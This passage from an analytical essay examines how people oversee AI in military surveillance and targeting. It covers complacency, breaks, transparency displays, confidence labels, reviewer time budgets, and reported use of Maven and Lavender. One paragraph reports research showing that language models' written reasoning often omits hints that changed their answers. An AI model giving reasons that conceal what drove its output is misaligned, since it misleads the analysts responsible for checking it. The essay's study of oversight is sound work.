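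Choosing experienced analysts or sending reminders is unlikely to be enough to prevent complacency about automation. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. Experiencing failures seems to help more than hearing about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid while training them on a simulated process plant. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough.

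### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to divide her time, and she should spend the least on the most reliable one. Even if she divides her time perfectly, she will miss some failures.

Suppose an analyst's most sensible plan is to look over the unboxed part of a video feed once every ten minutes, and a launcher crosses that part in three minutes. She has a 30% chance of seeing it. If she misses it, an investigator who knows only the outcome may call her complacent, although she followed the best plan available.

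The tile example shows how quickly checking loses its value as a detector improves. At five seconds a tile, she would find one launcher for every three and a half hours she spent checking the tiles left unboxed at the high threshold. At the low threshold, the detector leaves only one launcher unboxed, and she would need up to 13.6 hours to find it. Both figures assume that she recognises every launcher she looks at. Whether three and a half hours is too long to spend on finding one launcher depends on what it could do to the brigade at the river.

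To tell complacency from sensible sampling, a team has to decide how much checking the situation warrants before looking at what the analyst did. That amount depends on the detector's miss rate, the harm a miss would do, how long objects stay in view and the analyst's other tasks. The team can then compare the plan with a log of the areas she opened or zoomed in on. Bahner and colleagues could measure complacency this way because they knew which plant readings a person needed in order to verify each diagnosis.

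It also helps to see whether she checks more often when she should, such as when fog reduces the detector's accuracy or when the feed moves from empty hills to the river crossing. If she checks less only because she now has a second feed to watch, she may be dividing her time as well as anyone could, and the fault lies with whoever assigned her both feeds.

The 1993 experiment doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because software that keeps changing gives people a good reason to check it more often. Part of the gap between 33% and 82% may therefore reflect sensible behaviour. But a team can't rely on an analyst's sense of how much checking is enough if she learned it during months when nothing went wrong, because she will have learned little from them about the first day of snow.

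### Quiet hours

In an experiment published in 2013, Mary Cummings and colleagues had participants supervise a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system required their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted almost half the time. The best performer stayed on task for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower although he was distracted for nearly a third of it. He periodically turned back to the screen and gave it just enough attention to help when the software required his input.

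The experiment suggests that a good supervisor can sometimes look away. This applies best to events that the system announces or that stay pending until answered, such as a request to approve a new search area. When the detector fails to box a launcher, there is no alert and no pending request, so a supervisor who checks the screen only briefly will often miss it.

### The Uruzgan convoy

On 21 February 2010, after an overnight watch, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, whom US forces had mistaken for insurgents. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 Afghans killed and 12 injured. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), a Predator drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, a gunship crew and special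 forces on the ground had spent more than four hours trying to decide who was in the convoy.

*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay that cites the investigation file page by page, shows how much the drone crew had to handle at once. Between 5:34 and 5:41 in the morning, the screeners sent the crew at least five chat messages, reporting a possible weapon, then a child, then two children. During the same period, the crew made three radio calls to the air controller on the ground, talked among themselves, and followed people who kept getting in and out of the vehicles.

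*In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reports that Air Force and Army officials later blamed information overload for the crew's failure to pass on crucial information. According to the official release, which doesn't mention overload, the crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force, and command posts failed to analyse the situation properly. A US Air Force statement (2010) likewise refers to communication, experience and decision-making.

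The exchanges in the essay fit the official version better. The crew did read the messages about children. The sensor operator swore at the first one and said he doubted children would be out at that hour. The pilot told the controller, but the screeners' "two children" became "two possible children". When the screeners later reported an adolescent, the sensor operator answered that teenagers can fight. Overload may have made the crew more likely to stick with what they already believed, but fewer messages would not necessarily have changed their minds. The screeners' civilian status doesn't seem to explain the error either. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that nothing they did or failed to do had negatively influenced the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011).

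The special operations headquarters in Kandahar is a clearer case of poor watching. The officer in charge that night usually monitored eight to ten operations at a time. He had been in the post for three weeks and had received little training. He acknowledged reports as they came in and looked at the drone video now and then, which McHale called "a pretty passive kind of watching". The headquarters log has no entries for the two hours after 5:36. All three officers senior to him were asleep, and he saw no need to wake them. He had the video and the chat in front of him, but his routine did not require him to form his own view of who was in the vehicles.

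### Breaks and rotation

Breaks have the longest research record of any remedy, although most of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers, not working ISR crews. In a 1958 experiment by Herbert Jenkins, even a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Such pauses would take up about 45 minutes of an eight-hour shift. An analyst watching recorded video can stop the playback, but with a live feed someone else has to watch during the break or the analyst has to catch up afterwards.

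Longer breaks need more people. If each analyst rests for 10 minutes after every 30 on watch, she covers three-quarters of the time, so three feeds need four analysts. Each change also needs a handover, because her replacement doesn't know which vehicles she has already dismissed.

Many teams rotate people between feeds instead of giving them breaks, so that they don't need an extra analyst to provide cover. Helton and Russell's results suggest that this may not work, since students who switched to another watch task were no better at detecting targets afterwards than those who had carried on. An analyst who leaves the video to monitor the radio for ten minutes is probably not resting. Helton and Russell also showed the resting students a countdown, because waiting for a recall that could come at any moment is itself a kind of watch. Teams can do something similar by telling analysts when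 their breaks will end, which takes almost no effort.

### Inserted targets

Airport X-ray machines can add an image of a gun or knife to the scan of a real bag and afterwards display a message that it was a test. This makes targets less rare and gives screeners immediate feedback, which helped in Mackworth's experiments. An ISR team could do the same with stored images, and could also use the results to measure detection.

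If one image in 1,000 contains a real launcher, inserting 19 more would raise the share to about 2% and, at 20 seconds each, add a little over six minutes of work. But observers in Wolfe's 2005 experiment still missed far more targets when 10% of images contained one than when 50% did, so spreading the insertions evenly may not achieve much. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people search better in the stretches of rare targets that followed. A burst of 20 images, half of them with launchers, would take about seven minutes. In earlier research described in the National Academies chapter, people who began with frequent signals also kept doing better after the signals became rare.

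False alarms also rise when people expect more targets. In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun varied the share of targets from 2% to 36% and found that hits and false alarms increased together. Like a low alert threshold, this trade-off suits an analyst who only sends drones for another look better than one who confirms targets for attack. The software also has to keep a practice launcher from leaving the analyst's workstation, because letting one reach a real target list would be worse than having a tired analyst. Inserting targets into live video is harder still, because a fake vehicle has to move convincingly with the camera without covering anything real.

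### Sharing the work according to load

Software can take over some tasks when an analyst is overloaded and hand them back when she has time. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes a manager program that does this, designed for ISR and built for the Air Force Research Laboratory. It moves tasks between analyst and machine based on how well each task is going and on physiological signs of the analyst's workload. Its developers tested the decision rules in simulation, so they could try many more scenarios than they could have run with people. But a simulated analyst tires and recovers as the programmers expect, so the tests can't show whether a real analyst would notice that a task had been reassigned, or would check the machine's work after it took over.

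In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy handed an automated engine-monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes. When the software took over again, these participants were better at catching its failures than people who had not had the manual period. An ISR team could hide the detector's boxes for ten minutes in a quiet hour and let the analyst search for herself. The detector can keep running in the background so that she can see afterwards anything it found that she missed.

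When work is shared according to the operator's load, software takes over most during bursts of activity, which may also be when the scene looks least like the software's training data. It would be safer to hand over to software the copying of coordinates and transcribing of radio traffic than the decision about whether a small figure beside a car is a child.

### Monitoring the analyst

A team can also measure whether an analyst is fit to stand watch. The simplest tool is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a key as soon as a timer appears on a screen. Testers count the responses that take half a second or longer. According to *The vigilance decrement*, the task normally lasts up to ten minutes, but even a three-minute version reveals lost sleep. It can show that an analyst has arrived too tired for a night shift, but it can't predict whether her mind will wander hours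 later.

To find that out, the team has to measure her during the watch. In Jenkins's experiment, people also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. On average, they detected signals best and made the fewest false reports when they reacted quickly to the light. An occasional harmless light on an analyst's screen could therefore roughly gauge her attention, although it gives her one more thing to respond to during a burst. Eye trackers like the one in the convoy study need no response, but they can't show whether she noticed what she looked at. Operators may resist or game any such measure if they think a commander will use it to discipline them.

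A warning that an analyst has stopped paying attention is useful only if someone can take her place. At Kandahar, the officers who might have relieved the man on watch were in bed, and it was up to him to decide whether to call them.

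## Showing the machine's reasoning while the feed moves

An attentive analyst still has to decide whether each label is right, and knowing the software's reasons might help her. But she would have to read them when she also needs to watch the video, and the detector may replace its output within seconds.

At four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read. A truck at 30 km/h covers 125 metres in that time. Reading explanations also leaves less time for other cues. In the earlier example, a detector at its middle threshold produced 58 cues, and the analyst could check all of them in 20 minutes and see nearly eight launchers. If she also read an explanation for each cue, she would get through 34 cues and see four or five launchers. The explanations would have to improve her judgement a great deal to make up for the three launchers she never looked at.

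### Transparency and explanation

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency, which helps people understand in real time what the software is doing, from explanation, which gives the logic or factors behind an output after the fact. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley similarly describes transparency as concerned with the present and near future, and explanation as mainly retrospective. Explanation builds a mental model, the user's general understanding of how the software behaves.

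For a vehicle at the river, a line beside the box reading "launcher, 80%, last clear view 40 seconds ago" would be transparency, while a page showing which parts of the image raised the score would be an explanation. The National Academies committee expects people under time pressure to decide mainly from the live display, and explanations to help them with later decisions. A fact such as "no launch tubes visible" can help the analyst immediately if she can take it in at a glance, or later if she reads it in a review.

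Researchers disagree about how much of its reasoning software should show while people are working with it. Endsley and others argue that software that learns changes too much for a user's mental model to stay accurate, so the screen has to show what the software is doing now. Christopher Miller argued in 2021 that people in demanding military settings have no attention to spare for evaluating software, and that they should learn about it in training and briefings beforehand or in debriefings afterwards.

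### Three levels for one vehicle

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), sets out what a transparent display should contain. Its model applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting) to the software. The table shows what the display might show at each level for one detection.

| Level | What it covers | Example at the river | An error it could expose |
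|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, aims and intended actions | "Tracking vehicle 7 as a launcher; camera will follow it" | The camera is about to follow the wrong vehicle |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "Length 11 m, radar signal nearby; launch tubes not visible" | The label depends on length, and a tanker is just as long |
| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | "Reaches trees in 40 s, track then probably lost; 80% launcher, 15% tanker" | The track will end before anyone can confirm the label |

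Unlike Endsley's levels, these levels don't build on one another, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. That seems reasonable for moving a camera, but it is riskier for identifying a target, because the missing launch tubes are reported only at level 2.

Chen and colleagues also warn against expecting trust to rise with transparency. If the software is unreliable, a good display should make people trust it less.

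### When people accept good advice and when they reject bad advice

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a top plan and a backup. The screen showed basic information about the plans, that information plus the reasons for them, or all of this plus projections and their uncertainty. According to the National Academies, adding reasons increased correct use of the software by 11% and correct rejection of its advice by 12%. Adding projections and uncertainty increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%.

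Stowers and colleagues, whose replication appeared in 2020, separated projections from uncertainty. Their participants also performed best when the screen showed everything.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a similar task. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, while allowing for rain and other conditions along the route. Software that was right 75% of the time recommended one vehicle, and the students had up to 25 seconds to accept it or pick the other.

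In half the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the software gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed bar charts of the software's calculations, with a symbol for every condition they took into account. If the software had left out rain on the route, the chart had no rain symbol, so in principle a student could catch every error by comparing the chart with the map. The table gives Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's results for the students who saw no confidence labels.

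| | Weights only | Calculations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In 100 missions, the students wrongly rejected about 11 good recommendations when they saw only the weights and about seven when they saw the calculations. They accepted about seven of the 25 bad ones either way. With the calculations on screen, they were better at telling good recommendations from bad (d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18) but also more inclined to agree, and the two changes cancelled out for bad recommendations.

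The extra information was still useful. In 20 practice missions without the software, these students had chosen correctly 84% of the time. Based on the table, they chose correctly in about 82% of missions with the basic display and 86.5% with the calculations. The comparison is rough because the practice was short and came first, but it suggests that the recommendations alone did not improve the students' choices.

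This kind of improvement can easily mislead a buyer. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and people respond as these students did. Showing the calculations would raise overall accuracy from about 84% to 90%, but the number of wrong recommendations accepted would stay at about 14 in every 1,000. A supplier could truthfully advertise a gain of six percentage points even though its customers would catch almost no more of the software's errors.

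Other studies had similar results. The gains came mostly from accepting good advice in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* and in their 2023 study with Vanessa Bowden on competing tasks. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, published in 2021, people given more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations.

The type of information shown may explain why Mercado's participants rejected more bad advice and Tatasciore's didn't. In studies like Mercado's, the display could identify a doubtful input, such as the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. The bar charts in the 2024 study showed wrong calculations as plainly as right ones, so students had to notice a missing symbol or a wrong number themselves. No experiment described here compares the two approaches directly. But if this explanation is right, an ISR display should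 give uncertain or missing evidence, such as "launch tubes not visible", priority over a list of everything that supports the software's label.

### A reason in three words

The best evidence that busy people can use a machine's reasons comes from *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and software suggested route changes. One version gave only the suggestion, another added a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third also gave the age of the report behind the reason, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

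When participants knew little about the alternative route, the short reason improved their choices and reduced complacency without adding to their workload. Participants who were also told how old the information was did about as badly as those who saw no reason. The age was probably hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have lifted. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons brought no general benefit and seemed to worsen performance among people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

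The first experiment counts against the strongest form of Miller's view, because people with several tasks benefited from a reason they could read in under a second. But it also shows that a little extra detail is enough to remove that benefit.

### Where accuracy, time, workload and trust part ways

The table compares higher and lower transparency in four experiments. In the experiment by Helldin and colleagues, people classified targets with an automated aid and were given information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty. The Helldin and Stowers results come from *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research.

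| Experiment | Accuracy | Response time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Better at accepting and rejecting | No longer | No higher | Higher |
| Stowers and colleagues | Better overall | Longer | No higher | Higher |
| Helldin and colleagues | More correct classifications | Longer | Higher | Higher |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | Better at accepting only | Shorter | Lower | Higher |

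A longer response time may be a good sign, because people may be reading the information. In target classification, the task in this table closest to ISR, the better results took more time and effort. In the 2024 study, shorter times came with a stronger tendency to agree, so the students may have treated the charts as reassurance instead of checking them.

Trust is the least useful of the four measures. It rose in all these experiments, whether or not people rejected more bad advice. In Wright's first convoy experiment, the group that performed best reported less trust than the other two. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) found in two studies that trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and that showing uncertainty did not raise it further.

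Reviews of the field are more favourable than these details suggest. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2022 and found significant support for using transparency to remedy the poor performance of people who are out of the loop. A systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues also link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without a general increase in workload or decision time. These conclusions are sound, but a single accuracy figure can combine a large gain in accepting good advice with no gain in rejecting bad advice.

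### Less help when the software is usually right

Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of trials how reliable the software was. More transparency helped people reject wrong advice in the blocks with less reliable software, but not in those with more reliable software, perhaps because they saw little reason to study the display.

Militaries want to field ISR software that seldom errs, but this reliability creates a serious difficulty because people may become complacent about the software's reasons as well as its labels. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) point out that people may also choose to check less to manage their workload.

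Results from trained staff are more encouraging, but they come from other kinds of work. Skraaning and Jamieson's 2021 research on nuclear control rooms generally supported transparency, which was easiest to apply to automation of individual components. Applying it to a whole work system could change operators' roles and how they worked together, with unexpected effects on performance. Expert operators also tend to supervise automation and step in when needed, whereas the students in these experiments judged one proposal at a time, and an image analyst does some of both.

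### Reasons that reassure

In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published experiments in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, people distrusted it, even when it was more accurate than they were. Telling them why it might err raised their trust and reliance, whether or not the increase was warranted. Explaining a system's weaknesses can therefore lead people to excuse its errors rather than become more cautious.

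The National Academies cite more recent research in which explanations increased trust or reliance even when they contained no meaningful new information. In John Lee and Katrina See's model of trust, people may also trust a source because it follows a familiar pattern, such as talking like a pilot. An analyst could likewise trust an explanation because it is written in fluent military vocabulary, which language models produce easily.

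Madison and colleagues list predictable, reliable and transparent technology as part of the framework for meaningful human control. An explanation panel could satisfy an inspector that the software is transparent while making targeting officers more likely to agree with the software.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly contributed most to a detector's score. If the colour covers a launcher's tubes, the analyst will probably conclude that the detector recognised the tubes. The map may not show this, because some heat-map methods mostly trace the edges of objects in the image. The result still looks plausible because the edges belong to the launcher.

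In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps reflect an image classifier's reasoning. They replaced the values the classifier had learned in training with random ones, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. A map that reflected its reasoning should then have changed completely. The maps from some methods did, but those from others hardly changed. A team should ask its supplier whether the heat maps in its own system pass this test.

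Another test is to cover part of the image and run the detector again. Suppose a vehicle scores 92% and the heat map highlights its tubes. If covering the tubes lowers the score only to 90%, but covering the tracks in the mud beside the vehicle lowers it to 31%, the map has highlighted the wrong thing. A grey patch can also change the score just by making the image unlike anything in the training data, so engineers should try several kinds of covering.

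Even an accurate heat map shows only where the detector found evidence, not whether it responded to the shape of the tubes, their colour or a shadow across them.

### Written reasons from language models

Older expert systems could show the actual reasoning behind their conclusions. The medical program MYCIN, for example, displayed the chain of rules it had used. A detector with fixed rules can likewise show that it flagged a vehicle because it was longer than eight metres and within two kilometres of the crossing. Such traces are faithful, but they can be very long and include far more than the user wants to know.

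A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, and they may omit what changed its answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning included the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for the models militaries use now. A team would have to run the test on its own model and repeat it each time it changed models.

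Suppose an analyst asks whether a vehicle is "the launcher reported yesterday". The model may answer yes because of the hint in her wording, but list the vehicle's length and its position near the trees as reasons. She would read this as an independent judgement. Rewording the question, as with recommendations, would show whether the hint affected the answer.

A reason can still be useful if it doesn't describe how the model produced the label. If the reason given is that tubes are visible and the analyst sees none, she should doubt the label, however it was produced. She needs a faithful account of the computation to predict when the software will fail next. But for judging one vehicle on a moving feed, a claim she can check in the image is more useful than a faithful account she can't check. A written reason should therefore link to the image or report it cites.

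### What a confidence label can do

In the 2024 vehicle experiment, about half the students also saw the software's recommendations labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". Their training had correctly told them that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, time, workload or trust, but students did use them. They rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" and 64% of those labelled "highly confident".

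This is dangerous when the confidence is wrong, as it was with the Air Force's experimental targeting aid. At the students' rates, people would accept 26 of 100 wrong recommendations with the lower confidence label and 36 with the higher one. Also showing the students the calculations did not prevent this effect.

McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that confidence information did help pilots deal with aircraft icing. Their aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. If there were only two options, a pilot could be right 75% of the time by doing the opposite of low-confidence advice. In the vehicle experiment, "somewhat confident" advice was still right 60% of the time. A person who can't check the advice should follow it whether it is right 60% or 90% of the time, so those labels shouldn't change her choice.

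She could still use the labels to decide where to check. In every 100 missions, the software made 25 errors, and 20 of them were among the 50 missions with the lower label. If she had time to check only half the missions, those 50 would include 80% of the errors, while a random half would include 50%. The students had only one task, so they didn't need to ration their checks. In studies by Wiczorek and Manzey, graded alarms helped people who had a second task. A team that uses labels like this should still check some high-confidence outputs at random, or it will never examine the other five errors.

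A single percentage also doesn't show what the software is uncertain about. The software may have a blurred image, confuse launchers with tankers, or be unable to predict where the vehicle will go, and each problem needs a different response. Chen and colleagues describe a 2013 study of automated air traffic control by Bass and others. In that study, graphics showing the noise in the aircraft's speed and heading data worked better than the system's overall probability, even when the system also explained the logic behind that probability. This fits the earlier suggestion that a display should flag doubtful inputs.

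How a display expresses the number also matters. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, although the share of errors falls from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend graphics or ranges over bare probabilities. They also advise designers to express military outcomes as chances of success, because people tend to take more risks when they think in terms of losses. Describing the chance of success suits a choice between missions, but for reviewing a target label, "one in ten of these is not a launcher" seems more useful because it reminds the reviewer of the error she is supposed to catch.

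### Four designs for a long watch

The National Academies leave open whether software should show this information continuously, in sequence or on demand. The table uses the example of an analyst following 12 vehicles on live video. Its times are rough assumptions.

| Design | Example | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant compact display | Box shaded by confidence, with "clear view 40 s ago" | Under a second per glance |
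| Detail on demand | One key opens the reasons and source images | 10 to 15 seconds each time |
| Alert when the basis changes | "Radar signal behind this label has stopped" | A few seconds, at an unplanned moment |
| Replay after the event | Ten cases reviewed after the watch | 20 minutes away from the feed |

With a constant display, the analyst doesn't have to suspect an error before she sees the information. Rovira and colleagues used green, yellow and red to show how reliable the information behind a scheduling aid was, partly according to its age. When people were busy, their performance fell less with this display than without it. But Wright's convoy result shows that displaying the age alone can do more harm than good. The screen should also show what the age means, for example by drawing a circle around the area the vehicle could have reached since it was last seen clearly. For a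 truck at 30 km/h, the circle's radius grows by about 8 metres every second.

Designers also have to avoid overloading a compact display. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that packed five kinds of information about trust and risk into one symbol. They warn that users would struggle to remember the combinations and that two nearly identical icons could mean different things. The machine's confidence, the time since the last clear view and one specific reason for doubt are probably enough to show beside a box on the feed.

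Showing details only on request keeps the screen clear, and operators may well prefer it. But *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that letting people choose the level of transparency did not make them more accurate than a fixed level. The design also weakens oversight, because an analyst opens the details when something looks doubtful, so a convincing decoy is likely to go unchecked. It works better for a second reviewer examining a stored image, or when analysts must open the details before nominating a target.

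Alerting an analyst only when the basis for a label changes could help in principle. An analyst who accepted a launcher label ten minutes ago has no reason to look again unless she learns that the radar signal has stopped or the camera has switched from visible light to infrared. The experiments described here didn't test such alerts, which could also become a nuisance. If the basis for each of 12 vehicles' labels changes every five minutes, the analyst gets 144 alerts an hour, or one every 25 seconds. If only one change in 20 could reverse a label, and the software alerts her only to those, she gets about seven an hour.

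The National Academies note that suppliers can also update a system's software remotely with little notice to the operator. A new model version changes the basis for every label on the screen, so the analyst should learn before her watch that the version has changed and which kinds of error have become more or less common.

Replay is the best place for full explanations because she can study them without missing anything on the feed, though it comes too late to help her reject an output she has already accepted. The recording should keep the image, label, confidence and reasons exactly as she saw them, because a language model asked afterwards to explain an old output may write an account that didn't exist when she made her decision.

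Dzindolet's result suggests that if the team replays only the software's errors, each with a good explanation, analysts may become more forgiving of it. A set of ten cases could include correct labels, wrong labels that analysts caught and wrong labels that they accepted, with the answers hidden until each analyst has decided again. An analyst who has learned from the replay that the detector confuses tankers with launchers at low camera angles should reject more of those wrong labels in the next set. If she doesn't, the replay hasn't improved her oversight, even if she feels that she understands the detector better.

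## Giving reviewers enough time to check

A rested analyst who can see the software's reasons can still approve a bad target nomination because 200 more are waiting. Her time for each one depends on the number of reviewers, the length of their shifts and the number of nominations. Armed forces seldom publish any of these figures, but an inspector with access to the unit can collect them.

### What a real check requires

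If software nominates a building as an enemy command post, the reviewer needs the original images and reports, with their dates, because the nomination shows only the software's interpretation of them. She also needs a source the software did not use, and time to compare it with the original material. Without that source, she can find faults in the software's reasoning but will probably miss faults in the data.

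The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse a nomination, and refusing must not count against her. A unit can penalize refusals without meaning to. If accepting takes one click, while refusing takes a page of justification and a call to a colonel, reviewers will learn to accept. Ranking reviewers by how many nominations they clear has the same effect.

A bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would write part of this into law. For its first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The rule would help, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent or current. A reviewer could satisfy the rule with an entry that someone typed into a database years ago, like the one behind the Minab school strike. A second AI detector working on a new image from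 a different sensor might expose the error, but it wouldn't meet the requirement.

### The time budget

Twenty reviewers working eight hours each have 9,600 minutes a day between them.

| Nominations a day | Minutes for each | Reviewers needed for 30-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 30 | 20 |
| 500 | 19.2 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 63 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 313 |

The 30 minutes is an assumption. A reviewer might take six minutes to open the original material and note its dates, eight to compare it with a recent image, eight to find and read an independent source, five to look for signs of civilians and three to record her decision. If she had only 9.6 minutes, she would have to stop partway through the image comparison, and if she had 1.9, she would still be opening the original material.

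Even 320 checks a day is optimistic because it leaves no time for breaks. If reviewers rest for ten minutes after every 30 minutes of work, the team has 7,200 minutes a day for checking, enough for 240 checks.

### Why queues grow so fast near capacity

Nominations arrive in bunches. If three reviewers have nothing to do at 10:00, they can't save that time for the rush at 11:00. A lightly loaded team clears the backlog from each rush in the next quiet spell, but a team working near its limit has few quiet spells, so it still has a backlog when the next rush starts.

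A standard queueing formula, Erlang C, shows the effect for the 20 reviewers, ignoring breaks. It assumes that nominations arrive at random, that checks average 30 minutes but vary widely, and that the load lasts long enough for the queue to settle.

| Nominations a day | Share of capacity | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 288 | 90% | 8 minutes |
| 304 | 95% | 23 minutes |
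| 317 | 99% | over 2 hours |

Adding just 16 nominations a day, from 288 to 304, nearly triples the wait. Above 320 a day, the queue keeps growing. At 500 a day, it grows by 180 daily, so after a week the team has 1,260 unchecked nominations, almost four days' work.

In practice, the queue may never get that long, because people under pressure shorten their checks. If 20 reviewers handle 1,000 nominations a day with no backlog, they can't be spending 30 minutes on each. A supervisor who watches only the length of the queue would mistake this for good performance, so she also needs to see how long each check takes.

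### Several approvals from one screen

Even with several approvals, many wrong nominations can get through. If each of three reviewers catches 40% of wrong nominations, and their errors are independent, about 22 out of 100 will get past all three.

But suppose that half the errors are visible on the nomination screen and the other half are hidden because the underlying data are wrong. Each reviewer catches 80% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, which is still 40% overall. Out of 100 wrong nominations, 60 now get past one reviewer, 52 past two and about 50 past three. The third reviewer catches fewer than two, and adding more reviewers would not catch any of the 50 hidden errors.

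If the second reviewer instead works from a different source and catches 60% of both kinds, only 24 wrong nominations get past the pair, fewer than get past three reviewers who share a screen.

Three ten-minute approvals take the same 30 minutes as one full check. Each may take even less time if the reviewer assumes that someone else has checked properly, as the planners of the 1999 Belgrade strike assumed the CIA had. An inspector who finds five signatures on a target folder should ask what each signatory checked that the others had not.

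### What the reported numbers count

Public figures about the Maven Smart System (MSS) in the Iran war mix targets that software processed with targets that US forces struck. The processing figures come from Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The longest count of strikes comes from the White House and appears in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

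| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 a day | Targets the system could process before it had language models | GZERO Media |
| 5,000 a day | Targets it could process with them | GZERO Media |
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | CSIS |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | Pace of the strike campaign | CSIS, cited by Newsmax |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | White House, cited by Klare |

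The strike figures are consistent, since 13,000 in 38 days is about 342 a day. They don't include how many nominations reached a reviewer or how many the reviewer refused. The 5,000 processed is a capacity, and many processed items may have been duplicates, low priorities or detections that nobody nominated. Comparing it with the 400 struck therefore doesn't show that people rejected 92% of the software's suggestions.

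The first day's total is also a poor guide to review time, because officers may have reviewed many of that day's targets weeks or years earlier. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* explains that intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, and a list of places not to strike, before other staff write the war plan.

The later pace is a better test because more of those targets were probably new. At that pace, twenty reviewers could have spent 19 to 32 minutes on each struck target, minus any time they spent on nominations they refused. Nobody has published the real number of reviewers, so the actual time per target could be much longer or shorter.

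It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, but Manson said in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that hitting 1,000 targets in a day need not be the result of AI.

She also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" on potential targets, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and the summary doesn't say what happened after he clicked. Accepting a detection for further study would matter much less than approving a strike. Still, this behaviour is to be expected when software produces suggestions faster than people can examine them.

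### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, even though the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

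The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that an attack would be lawful.

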